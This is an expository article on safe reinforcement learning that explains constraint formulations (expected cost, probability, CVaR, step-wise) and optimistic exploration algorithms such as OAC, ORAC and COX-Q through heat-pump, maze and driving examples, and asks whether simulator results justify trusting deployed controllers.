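# Can a safe reinforcement learning agent that explores optimistically be trusted to respect its constraints once deployed?

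## Constrained reinforcement learning, simulators and deployment

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and adjusting to the results. In safe reinforcement learning, the program should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured harm, such as collisions or hours of discomfort, under a limit. Most of the evidence that such programs keep to their limits comes from computer simulations. Some newer programs also explore optimistically, meaning that while learning they favor actions whose results are uncertain but might be good. The example of a heated house introduces the ideas needed to judge whether such a program can be relied on once it controls real equipment.

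### A controller for a heated house

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated family house in Brussels with an electric heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. Every fifteen minutes, a controller sets how hard the compressor works, on a scale from zero to one. The controller should use little electricity and keep the indoor temperature within a comfort band, which is narrow when the family is home and wider when they are out.

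The controller is the *agent*, and everything it acts on (the house, the weather, the residents) is the *environment*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that control engineers call these the controller and the plant. The *policy* is the rule that turns the agent's current information into an action. In the Brussels house, the policy is a small neural network. It takes in 27 numbers, including the distance to each edge of the comfort band, the time of day, the last compressor setting and the weather forecast, and outputs the next compressor setting.

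An *episode* is one period of interaction with a fixed length, here a week of heating during training and two weeks during testing. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number it tries to maximize, which here is the negative of the electricity used. The sum of the rewards is the *return*. Most methods multiply each successive reward by a higher power of a discount factor slightly below one, so that the near future counts for more than the distant future.

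In safe reinforcement learning, *cost* measures unsafe or unwanted events and is kept separate from the reward. For the house, it is the number of degrees by which the temperature lies outside the band, added up over time in Kelvin-hours, so one degree too cold for three hours makes three Kelvin-hours. The electricity bill is part of the reward.

### The limit and its price

The simplest way to make an agent account for comfort is to multiply discomfort by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the reward. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all, and discomfort reached 2,390 Kelvin-hours per two-week test. Higher weights reduced discomfort but used increasingly more electricity per Kelvin-hour avoided. However, a designer cannot tell from a weight such as 0.4 how cold the house will get.

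A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) lets the designer write down the limit itself. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward, a cost and a cost limit $d$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected total cost, usually discounted as well. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance can do, so a mild week can make up for a freezing one. (Stricter versions put the limit on the worst few per cent of outcomes instead.) The discount matters too. Liebeskind and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 for the cost, which at four steps an hour reaches roughly a day ahead, whereas their tests report plain Kelvin-hours over two weeks. The quantity under the limit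 and the quantity in the results table are related, but they are not the same number.

Many algorithms solve the problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$, which works as a price on cost. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

and during training the algorithm keeps changing the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\bigl(\hat{J}_c - d\bigr),$$

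with $\hat{J}_c$ an estimate of the current policy's cost and $\eta$ a small step size. The price never goes below zero, and most implementations cap it. Suppose the limit is 10 Kelvin-hours, the estimate is 14 and the step size is 0.05. The price then goes up by 0.2, and every further Kelvin-hour weighs more heavily against the electricity saved. Once the estimate drops under 10, the price starts to fall. The multiplier is therefore a weight like the fixed one above, except that the algorithm finds it.

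The Lagrange multiplier converges only if the limit is attainable. Liebeskind and colleagues set $d = 0$, meaning no discomfort at all, in a house that could begin an episode outside the comfort band and had no means of cooling. No policy can meet that limit, and in all ten training runs the multiplier climbed to its ceiling of 100 and stayed there. The two kinds of constrained learner left 7.5 and 12.7 Kelvin-hours of discomfort on average. A conventional controller left 59, though it had no forecast of when the band would tighten and so could not heat in advance. The learners' results are decent for a house, but the trained policies do not satisfy the constraint they were given.

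### Critics, exploration and optimism

Nobody can compute $J_c$ exactly for a neural network in a complicated house, so the agent learns an estimate. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the usual split between an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second critic that predicts future cost. The penalty weight $\lambda$ typically depends on this second critic's prediction. If the prediction is too low, $\lambda$ falls while the house is still too cold.

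*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an *on-policy* learner as one that learns the value of the policy it is currently following. An *off-policy* learner follows one policy and learns the value of another. It can store old experience and reuse it many times, so it generally needs fewer interactions with the environment, which is a large advantage when each interaction takes fifteen minutes or could damage a car. Off-policy learning therefore involves two policies. The *target policy* is the one being learned, which someone will later test and deploy. The *exploration policy* chooses the actions during data collection.

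Some exploration is unavoidable. A controller that always repeats the best heating schedule it has tried will never find that a slow start at four in the morning uses less electricity than a hard start at six. But exploring gives up immediate reward and may lead the agent into situations it cannot recover from.

*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* is one rule for deciding what to try. Suppose the controller has run schedule A on fifty mornings, and it reliably takes 10 kilowatt-hours. It has run schedule B only twice, and its estimates for B range from 8 to 13. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, as this does, is called epistemic uncertainty. An optimistic agent assumes that B takes 8 kilowatt-hours and runs it again. If B does take 8, the agent has found a schedule that uses less energy than A. If B takes 13, the estimate rises and the agent goes back to A. The rule works because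 acting on an estimate that is too optimistic produces the data that correct it.

The same rule applied to comfort takes the optimistic estimate for Schedule B, which is 0, although the schedule might cause anything between 0 and 4 Kelvin-hours of discomfort. The agent will correct this estimate too, but only after the family has sat in the cold. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) describe the general problem in *AlwaysSafe*. A method that is optimistic about both reward and cost has a proven bound on its total shortfall in reward and in safety over the whole of learning, but they note that the policy in use during learning "might be unsafe".

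### Three costs and two kinds of deployment

The sentence "the agent kept its cost under the limit" can refer to three measurements. *Data-collection cost* is what the exploration policy incurs during training. *Test cost* is what the target policy incurs when researchers evaluate it, normally in the same simulator. *Real-system cost* is what a policy incurs in a real house or on a road.

In one driving experiment, an agent that had far more accidents than another during training did about as well in tests. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained several agents to cross a simulated junction without traffic lights and then tested each in 2,000 runs. An agent that explored optimistically, with no control on the cost of exploring, collided 18 times in the tests, and an agent with a deliberately conservative cost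 estimate collided 23 times. During training, however, the optimistic agent had 3,589 collisions and departures from the road, against 739 for the conservative one. Li and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the gap between 18 and 23 may well be luck. The roughly fivefold difference in training is harder to put down to chance, and the optimistic agent also had at least twice as many training accidents in the other two traffic situations.

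Li and colleagues want the limit $d$ to hold in both phases, and they remark that on-policy methods satisfy this naturally. This is true in a narrow sense, because the two costs are equal when the same policy is used in both phases, but both can still exceed the limit. In the same experiment, the on-policy agent had more accidents during training than any of the off-policy agents in all three situations, and far more in the tests.

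McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) state in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that their method, whose exploration rule the optimistic driver used, aims for safe policies at deployment but does not guarantee safe exploration. In one of their tests, a building task, the cost represents departures from a comfort band and has a limit of 720 per simulated month. Their trained agents averaged about 630. That figure comes from testing after training, so it does not show how uncomfortable the simulated building was while the agents learned, and it was not measured in a physical building.

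Simulators are useful for training because simulated discomfort harms nobody and because they are fast. Each Brussels controller learned from 1.2 million fifteen-minute steps, or about 34 years of heating, in some ten to thirteen minutes on a single graphics processor. But somebody must first build the simulator, and Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observes that many real problems lack a sufficiently accurate one.

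Evidence on constraint violations in real systems is correspondingly scarce. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found only 43 days of peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, spread over four studies, and added a month of testing in an occupied house in Indiana. The agent used no simulator. It first learned by imitating a month of records from the existing heating system, and it kept adjusting itself every night after it took over the thermostat. It saved about 21% of the heat pump's energy (margin of error 3 to 38%), partly by keeping the house cooler. The residents reported discomfort three times, the first time on the second day.

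That experiment was a *learning deployment*, meaning that the agent kept changing while its actions affected people. Most of its internal parameters were still drifting when the month ended, so the policy running in late February was different from the one that had started in January. But it was a mild form of learning deployment, because the agent always took the action that looked best at the time and never tried anything for the sake of information. An optimistic explorer would also try actions to gain information.

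The alternative is *frozen deployment*, in which engineers finish training the agent, fix its policy and install it. The agent then neither explores nor learns again. Whether one can trust an optimistic explorer depends on the kind of deployment. Under frozen deployment, optimism matters only through its effect on which situations the agent saw in training and how well its critics and policy learned from them. Under learning deployment, the data-collection cost is also the real-system cost. Each optimistic experiment takes place in someone's house, and every update produces a policy that nobody has tested.

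### From simulator results to trust

Suppose a trained policy has met its limit in a simulator, and an engineer concludes that it will also meet the limit once deployed. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The constraint states what must not happen. The cost has to count the events that matter, and the limit has to sit where tolerable turns into intolerable. In the Indiana house, two of the three complaints came when the indoor temperature was 18 °C, exactly what the residents had asked for at that hour. A cost defined as distance from the requested temperature would have been zero.

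2. The policy measured is the policy deployed. Test cost describes the target policy, usually with exploration switched off, and the figure carries over only if that same policy goes into the building.

3. Its cost was estimated correctly. The training algorithm depends on a critic's prediction, and the final report depends on a limited number of test episodes and training runs. For the constrained learners in the Brussels house, discomfort varied between training runs by about half its average.

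4. The real system behaves like the simulator. The Brussels controllers received perfect weather forecasts. In Indiana, the agent planned in units of heating power, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures in steps of half a degree and relied on a sensor in a different place from the agent's own.

5. It goes on doing so. The Brussels simulator contains one year of weather and one family with regular habits. A real heat pump wears, families change their hours, and a policy may run for many winters.

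Each premise can fail separately, and any one failure breaks the inference, however good the test results were. For a frozen policy, an engineer can secure the second premise by installing the tested version and leaving it unchanged. An agent that keeps learning departs from the tested version at its first update, so trust in it has to rest on something that limits its constraint cost while it learns.

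## What it means for a policy to respect a constraint

A cost limit of 5 can mean that episodes cost at most 5 on average, that nearly all of them cost at most 5, or that no single step ever costs more than 5. A policy can satisfy one of these and break the others, so it matters which one the designer specified and what the cost counts.

### Four kinds of limit

Let $c_t \ge 0$ be the cost at step $t$ and $C = \sum_t c_t$ the total for an episode, leaving out the discount factor to keep the formulas comparable. The CMDP limits the average of $C$ over episodes, the *expected cumulative cost*:

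$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a second kind beside it, a *probability constraint*, which caps the share of episodes that go over the limit:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon.$$

A constraint on the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Writing $F_C^{-1}(u)$ for the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed, it requires

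$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \;\le\; d.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, one sorts the episodes by cost, takes the most expensive twentieth and averages them. Finally, a *step-wise constraint* ignores totals and applies a limit $w$ to each step:

$$c_t \le w \ \text{ for every } t, \text{ with probability } 1.$$

For the same $d$, the CVaR constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average over all episodes. It also implies the probability constraint with $\varepsilon = \alpha$, because if more than 5% of episodes went over the limit, the worst 5% would all be over it, and so would their average. Neither converse holds. A probability constraint doesn't bound the cost of the episodes that go over the limit, so it implies neither of the other two. An expected-cost constraint limits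 bad episodes only weakly, since it allows up to one in ten to reach ten times the limit or more.

A step-wise limit of $w$ caps the total cost of a $T$-step episode at $T \times w$, so it implies the other three constraints if $T \times w$ is at most $d$, but not necessarily otherwise. A limit on the total generally still allows individual steps to have very high costs. The exception is a limit of zero on expected cost or CVaR, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if practically all of them are zero.

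### The guarded maze

McCarthy and colleagues tested their agents in a small grid maze with two paths to the goal. The short path earns more reward but crosses a cell where a guard may be standing, and the agent cannot see whether the guard is there. Crossing costs 2 without the guard and 20 with him. The long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path has an expected cost of

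$$0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7,$$

which is within the limit. An agent with an expected-cost constraint should therefore take the short path, as theirs did in every training run, and meet the guard about once in seven episodes. The worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, four times the limit.

The table applies all four constraints to the maze, with a limit of 5 throughout and both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ set to 5%. The middle column adds a rarer guard.

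| Constraint | Short path, guard in 15% of episodes | Short path, guard in 4% | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 4.7, passes | 2.72, passes | 4, passes |
| Probability of exceeding 5 | 15%, fails | 4%, passes | 0%, passes |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20, fails | 16.4, fails | 4, passes |
| Largest cost in one step | 20, fails | 20, fails | 4, passes |

McCarthy and colleagues describe their CVaR agents as trained to stay within the limit in 95% of episodes. The middle column shows that a CVaR constraint is stricter than this. With a guard in 4% of episodes, the short path stays within the limit 96% of the time but still fails the constraint, because the rare bad episodes exceed the limit by so much. For the short path to pass, the guard would have to appear in fewer than about one episode in 120.

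In another version of the maze, the guard is present in 10% of episodes. The short path then has an average cost of 3.8, less than the long path, so an agent that minimized expected cost and ignored reward would still take the path past the guard.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) points out that the best policy under an expected-cost constraint may combine rare catastrophes with frequent excessive caution. Suppose the guard were present a quarter of the time. Always taking the short path would cost 6.5 on average and violate the constraint. But an agent that took the short path in 40% of episodes and the long path in the rest would average exactly 5 and satisfy it. This agent would earn more reward than one that always took the long path, but it would still meet the guard in one episode out of ten.

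### What benchmark limits permit

Many published results on safe reinforcement learning come from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the two tasks that McCarthy and colleagues chose, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot collides with an obstacle, enters a hazard zone or presses the wrong button. They limited the total cost to 10 per 400-step episode. A robot can therefore satisfy the constraint while doing something unsafe in ten steps of every episode, or 2.5% of the time. The benchmark's usual limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode allows the same share.

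Whether this is alarming depends on the event. *AutoCost* (2023) describes the hazards as "dangerous (but non-physical) areas", which a robot can drive straight through, whereas pillars are solid obstacles. Ten steps that incur a cost might be one slow drive across a hazard or ten separate collisions. The cost also doesn't always reflect severity. In the speed-limit tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a step incurs a cost of 1 whether the robot is slightly over the limit or at twice the limit. A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), still assigns a flat cost for speeding, leaving the permitted region and touching the ground with a restricted limb, though some of its other costs grow with the size of the violation.

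A policy can keep its average cost under the limit and still exceed the limit in many episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents to steer a simulated car to a goal with a cost limit of 25, and tested each of five training runs in 1,000 episodes. One version, with a constraint on expected cost, met the limit with an average of 24.4 but exceeded it in 36.4% of episodes. Those episodes averaged 46.0, so the others must have averaged about 12. A plain Lagrangian agent averaged 19.2 and still exceeded 25 in 29.2% of episodes.

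Their own method constrains only the part of each total that lies above the limit, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)_+] \le 0$, where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. Taken literally, this forbids any episode from exceeding the limit. The trained agent exceeded it in 9.4% of episodes. That is a large improvement, and it cost only about 2% of the return compared with the agent that averaged 24.4. But the stricter formula did not produce the behavior it describes. (The algorithm allows a small tolerance during training, and its estimates of cost are imperfect.)

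Researchers then average again, over training runs. In the harder of McCarthy and colleagues' two robot tasks, the optimistic agents had to keep the average cost of the worst half of episodes at 10 or below. The mean over ten training runs was 9.6, which McCarthy and colleagues count as satisfying the constraint. But the spread between runs was 3.5, so some of the ten policies very probably broke the limit, and an engineer who installs a single policy could get one of those.

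### Limits at every step

Some constraints must hold at every step, not only on average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Correct decisions at other times do not make up for one early release.

Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, measure failures of this kind with a sum in which a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one. If $\tau$ is the highest cost a safe state may have, the violation over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is

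$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(c(s_h^k)-\tau\bigr)_+ ,$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. Take a three-step episode with costs 0, 0 and 0.9, and a threshold of 0.3. The total of 0.9 is exactly what three steps at the threshold would cost, so a limit of 0.9 on the episode finds nothing wrong. The step-wise violation is 0.6, all of it from the last step.

Learning under such a constraint is harder, partly because the agent must also avoid states from which it cannot rule out reaching an unsafe one. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has not yet hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. Xiong and colleagues call such states *potentially unsafe* and find them by working backwards from the unsafe states. At each step, they add every state in which all available actions have some chance of leading to a state already in the set. If the starting state ends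 up in the set, no policy can satisfy the constraint. The learner therefore needs to know every state an action might lead to, however unlikely, whereas a very unlikely outcome often hardly matters for an expected cost.

An agent that begins with no knowledge can find out which states are unsafe only by visiting some of them. Xiong and colleagues' optimistic algorithm treats states as safe until the data suggest otherwise. Its total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps roughly doubles the violation. Violations become rarer over time, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) likewise concludes that nobody can guarantee hard limits during training without prior knowledge of how the system responds to actions.

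Methods that do give such guarantees need that knowledge in advance. The assumptions Zhao and colleagues list include equations for the system, a simulator accurate enough to check each action before it is taken, and an initial policy known to be safe. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) reviews earlier proofs, which assumed either that only actions could be unsafe, not states, or that each action led to a single known next state. Even full knowledge may not be enough to guarantee compliance at every step. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that strict compliance is impractical if the cost of a step is random and has no upper bound, and instead aims for compliance with high probability.

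*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) argues instead that step-wise constraints are easier to handle than cumulative ones, in theory and in practice. It has a point about the form of the problem, because a limit on the total that must hold with certainty is equivalent to a step-wise limit equal to the remaining budget. If ten unsafe steps are permitted and the agent has taken seven, the next step may add at most three to the total. An algorithm can compare each action with that number, but the comparison is only as good as the prediction of how much the action will add and where it will lead, and the difficulties in the other papers come from that prediction.

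Zhao and colleagues separate methods that aim to be safe once training has finished from methods that must be safe throughout training. The first kind is enough for an agent that was trained in a simulator and stops learning once deployed. An agent that keeps learning after deployment needs the second kind, which requires stronger assumptions.

### Harms that the cost leaves out

All four constraints limit only what the cost function counts. The car results above come from the first level of Safety-Gymnasium's goal task, where a vase stands in the robot's way but "the agent is not penalized for hitting it", according to the code in *Task Example*. A policy could hit the vase in every episode and still have a cost of zero.

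The second level does count vases, but it combines time in hazard zones, contact with vases and setting vases in motion into a single cost, so an agent can offset more of one with less of another. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained an agent with a separate limit for each. When they relaxed only the hazard limit, hazard cost rose from 2.66 to 5.89 per episode and the cost of moving vases stayed about the same. Separate limits prevent an agent from offsetting one harm against another, but they cover only the harms that someone has specified.

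SafeLife, a benchmark that Weights & Biases hosts, tests whether agents avoid harm they were not told about. The agents earn reward for tasks such as removing red cells from a grid. The benchmark also scores their side effects, but researchers are not supposed to reveal that score to the agent during training. A low side-effect score is then evidence that the agent avoids such harm, while a low cost is not if the agent trained on it.

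### Where an average is good enough

Researchers constrain expected cost partly for a practical reason, which Wachi and colleagues explain: it has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. With the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed, the penalized reward is an ordinary reward, so standard algorithms can train on it and much of the existing theory still applies. Limits on bad episodes require additional components, such as a critic that predicts the distribution of possible costs or a policy that tracks the cost it has already accumulated.

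An average is also the right thing to limit for some harms. Gearbox wear and electricity bills add up over time, and over many episodes the average cost per episode will be close to the expected cost. Mild discomfort is similar, up to a point. The building task of McCarthy and colleagues also simulates power cuts, during which the agent has to rely on solar power and a battery. Their optimistic agents met the monthly comfort limit, but temperature violations occurred in 65% of time steps during power cuts. A household might accept the monthly total and still object to such frequent violations during power cuts.

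With collisions and injuries the argument breaks down, because an uneventful trip does nothing for the person hurt on another one. A defender of expected cost can reply that the limit should then be very small. If each unsafe step costs 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps, as Wachi and colleagues show. A limit of 0.001 would therefore keep the risk to one episode in a thousand. (The same rule applied to a limit of 10 gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1.)

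This reasoning is mathematically sound, but it requires counting violations without discounting. McCarthy and colleagues' robots learned with a discount factor of 0.99, under which an unsafe step at the end of a 400-step episode weighs less than 2% as much as one at the start. The agent must also stay within the limit, and confirming a risk of one in a thousand takes thousands of test episodes. Zhao and colleagues report that standard methods keep violating constraints even when the limit is set to zero. *AutoCost* attributes much of this problem to the cost function and searches automatically for a better one. In its simulated tasks, the resulting agents committed no violations once trained.

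## Optimistic exploration guided by learned estimates

An optimistic explorer needs to estimate its uncertainty, and in large problems it uses its critics to do so. Three algorithms take this approach, each building on the last. Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC, 2019) handles only reward, ORAC (2025) adds a cost limit, and COX-Q (2026) restricts how far exploration may push the cost.

### Optimism about reward

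Off-policy agents tend to overestimate reward because the policy favors actions whose estimates are too high. The usual remedy is to train two critics from different random starting points and use the lower estimate. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) showed that this remedy hampers exploration. The policy moves to the action where the lower estimate peaks and then concentrates around it. If the peak is an error, the agent seldom tries the actions that would reveal the error. The agent also samples evenly on both sides of its average action, even though earlier versions of the policy have usually covered one side already.

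OAC uses the same two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, to measure epistemic uncertainty. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it computes an upper bound on reward:

$$Q_r^{\mathrm{UB}}(s,a) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} + \beta\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}.$$

If the critics predict returns of 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and half the difference is 2. With $\beta = 1$, the upper bound is 14, the higher prediction. With $\beta = 4$, which ORAC later used, the bound is 20, well above both predictions.

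The target policy draws its actions from a bell curve with mean $\mu_T$ and covariance $\Sigma$. OAC obtains its exploration policy by moving the mean in a direction that raises the upper bound:

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma g}},$$

where $g$ is the slope of the upper bound at $\mu_T$. The number $\delta$ limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The covariance stays the same.

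For a single action, such as the compressor setting of a heat pump, the formula gives a shift of $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations up or down. If the target policy has a mean setting of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then $\delta = 0.5$ moves the mean to 0.6 or 0.4. The shift is the same size however steeply the upper bound changes with the setting, even if the bound is nearly flat.

The KL limit keeps the agent near actions where the estimates are reasonably accurate, and Ciosek and colleagues add that it makes catastrophic actions less likely. But it only limits the difference between two policies, and a small difference can still cause harm. Near an obstacle, for example, a slight change in steering can cause a collision.

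OAC recomputes the shift at every step and uses it only to choose the next action. The critics and the target policy still learn from the lower estimates. On a simulated humanoid robot, OAC reached a return of 5,033 (90% confidence interval ±147), compared with 4,586 (±117) for Soft Actor-Critic, the standard algorithm it extends. On four other robots the benefit ranged from modest to none, and on one of them the results varied too much to rank the algorithms. None of these tasks had a cost limit.

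### Optimism about cost as well

McCarthy and colleagues built ORAC, short for Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic, on an algorithm called Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC). WCSAC constrains the conditional value at risk of the cost. Its cost critic predicts a whole distribution of future costs, divided into quantiles, and the algorithm averages the worst ones. ORAC trains several such critics, two in the maze and five in the larger tasks. For the $k$-th quantile it takes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the critics' predictions and computes

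$$\hat q_k = \mu_k - \beta_c\,\sigma_k .$$

It then averages the worst of these lowered quantiles to get $Q_c^{\mathrm{LB}}$, an optimistic estimate of a bad outcome. The exploration policy therefore guards against bad luck, but where the critics disagree it assumes the lower cost. Its mean moves in a direction that raises

$$Q_r^{\mathrm{UB}} - \bar\lambda\, Q_c^{\mathrm{LB}}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda - (d - Q_c^{\mathrm{LB}})\bigr\},$$

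where $\lambda$ is the ordinary Lagrange multiplier and $d$ the limit. ORAC is thus optimistic about cost as well as reward. Other algorithms, some of them with proofs, take the high end of the cost range instead.

The optimistic cost estimate also affects the weight $\bar\lambda$. Suppose the limit is 5, $\lambda$ is 3, and the critics' estimates of a bad episode's cost have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\beta_c = 1$, the optimistic estimate is 4, so the weight falls to 2. Using the mean estimate would have raised it to 4. ORAC therefore explores with half the weight on cost that the mean estimate would give, even though that estimate predicts a violation.

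McCarthy and colleagues start training with a shift size of 4 and reduce it steadily to zero by the end. Their formula multiplies the standard deviation by this number, so for a single action the first shifts move the mean by four standard deviations. Early in training, the exploration policy can therefore behave very differently from the target policy.

### ORAC's results

The guarded maze shows why optimism about cost can be useful. Only the long path meets the CVaR constraint, because a guard can appear on the short one. McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times for 500,000 steps. When the guard was present in 15% of episodes, ORAC settled on the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. When it was present in 10%, ORAC did so in eight runs and WCSAC in three. ORAC also needed fewer steps. Counting each failed run as 500,000 steps, it averaged 230,000 against WCSAC's 308,000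 with the guard at 15%, and 263,000 against 425,000 at 10%.

In one failed example run, the WCSAC agent took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which kept the agent from trying the path and correcting the estimate. Since the costs lie on the paths, an agent that takes neither presumably stays within its limit. The improvement in the maze is therefore mainly that more agents reach the goal, which doesn't show that ORAC prevents more violations. With ten runs per algorithm, neither gap would be conclusive alone, though both point the same way. A small bonus in one corner of the maze also encouraged all the agents to explore the long path.

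In the two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a robot must reach a goal among fixed obstacles (PointGoal1) or press the right button among fixed and moving obstacles (PointButton1). The limit of 10 applied to the "tail cost", which is the average cost of either the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Task and constrained part | WCSAC return | WCSAC tail cost | ORAC return | ORAC tail cost |
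|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst half | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst half | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

ORAC met the limit in three of the four cases, and WCSAC met it in one. In the hardest case both exceeded the limit, ORAC by more, but ORAC also had a higher return. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which in the hardest case had a standard deviation of 4.7 for ORAC and 2.8 for WCSAC.

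The outcome also depends on settings that an engineer would have to guess. For PointButton1 with the worst half constrained, McCarthy and colleagues report eight versions of ORAC, which differ in the two optimism parameters and the number of cost critics. Only two met the limit. The tail cost was 14.6 with three cost critics, 9.6 with five and 14.1 with eight. Most of the versions had only four training runs, so these differences may be noise. The version in the table has the lowest tail cost of the eight, and a version that looks best among several noisy ones will often do worse when retrained.

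The method WCSAC used to estimate CVaR affected the tail cost more than optimistic exploration did. With the constraint applied to the worst half of outcomes, the original method gave tail costs of 14.3 in PointGoal1 and 25.8 in PointButton1 over five runs. A newer method, which the table uses for both algorithms, reduced these to 9.0 and 13.0. Adding optimistic exploration then changed the tail cost little in PointGoal1 and lowered it by about 2 in PointButton1.

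In CityLearn, a simulated building task with a monthly comfort limit of 720, both risk-averse agents met the limit. Their average costs in the worst 5% of episodes were 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC. The reward is negative because it measures the building's demand on the grid. ORAC scored −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418, an improvement of about 8%. An agent that constrained only the average cost scored −606, but its average cost of 773 broke the limit. ORAC closed roughly a seventh of the reward gap between WCSAC and this agent. During power cuts, ORAC had temperature violations in 65% of time steps, compared with 70% for WCSAC.

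These results all come from tests of the target policy, and McCarthy and colleagues name safety during training as future work.

### Restricting the direction and the step

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning) to also limit the cost incurred during data collection. COX-Q keeps the optimistic shift but changes the shift's direction and length.

The direction depends on whether the critics' average cost estimate is above the limit. Below the limit, COX-Q follows the reward alone. (The paper's text gives this rule, but its pseudocode still subtracts the weighted cost.) Above it, COX-Q starts from the usual compromise, the slope of the reward minus $\lambda$ times the slope of the cost. If that direction would lower the optimistic reward or raise the optimistic cost, the two objectives conflict, and COX-Q takes the nearest direction that does neither.

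Suppose a simulated car can accelerate and steer. Its optimistic reward rises by 4 per unit of acceleration and doesn't depend on steering. Its optimistic cost rises by 1 per unit of acceleration and by 1 per unit of steering to the left. If $\lambda$ is 1 and both actions have the same spread, the compromise is 3 units of acceleration and 1 unit of steering to the right. This direction raises the cost by $3 - 1 = 2$. COX-Q changes it to 2 units of acceleration and 2 units of steering to the right, so that the reward still rises and the estimated cost stays level.

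COX-Q then chooses the length of the step. Let $\eta$ be the longest step the KL limit allows, $\hat Q_c$ the average cost estimate at the target policy's mean action, and $s$ the rate at which this estimate rises along the chosen direction. The step is

$$\eta^* = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } s < 0,\\[2pt] \min\bigl\{\eta,\ (d-\hat Q_c)/s\bigr\} & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } \hat Q_c \le d,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } \hat Q_c > d. \end{cases}$$

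With a limit of 5, an estimated cost of 4.4 and a slope of 2, a full step of 0.5 would raise the estimate to $4.4 + 2 \times 0.5 = 5.4$, which is over the limit. The estimate can rise by only 0.6, so COX-Q shortens the step to $0.6/2 = 0.3$.

Now suppose the true cost at the starting point is 5.4 and the critics have underestimated it by 1. With a correct estimate, the rule would have given a step of 0 in this direction. Instead the agent takes the step of 0.3 and, if the slope is right, raises the true cost to 6.0. (Even a step of 0 only removes the optimistic shift. The agent then acts on its target policy, whose own cost may already be over the limit.)

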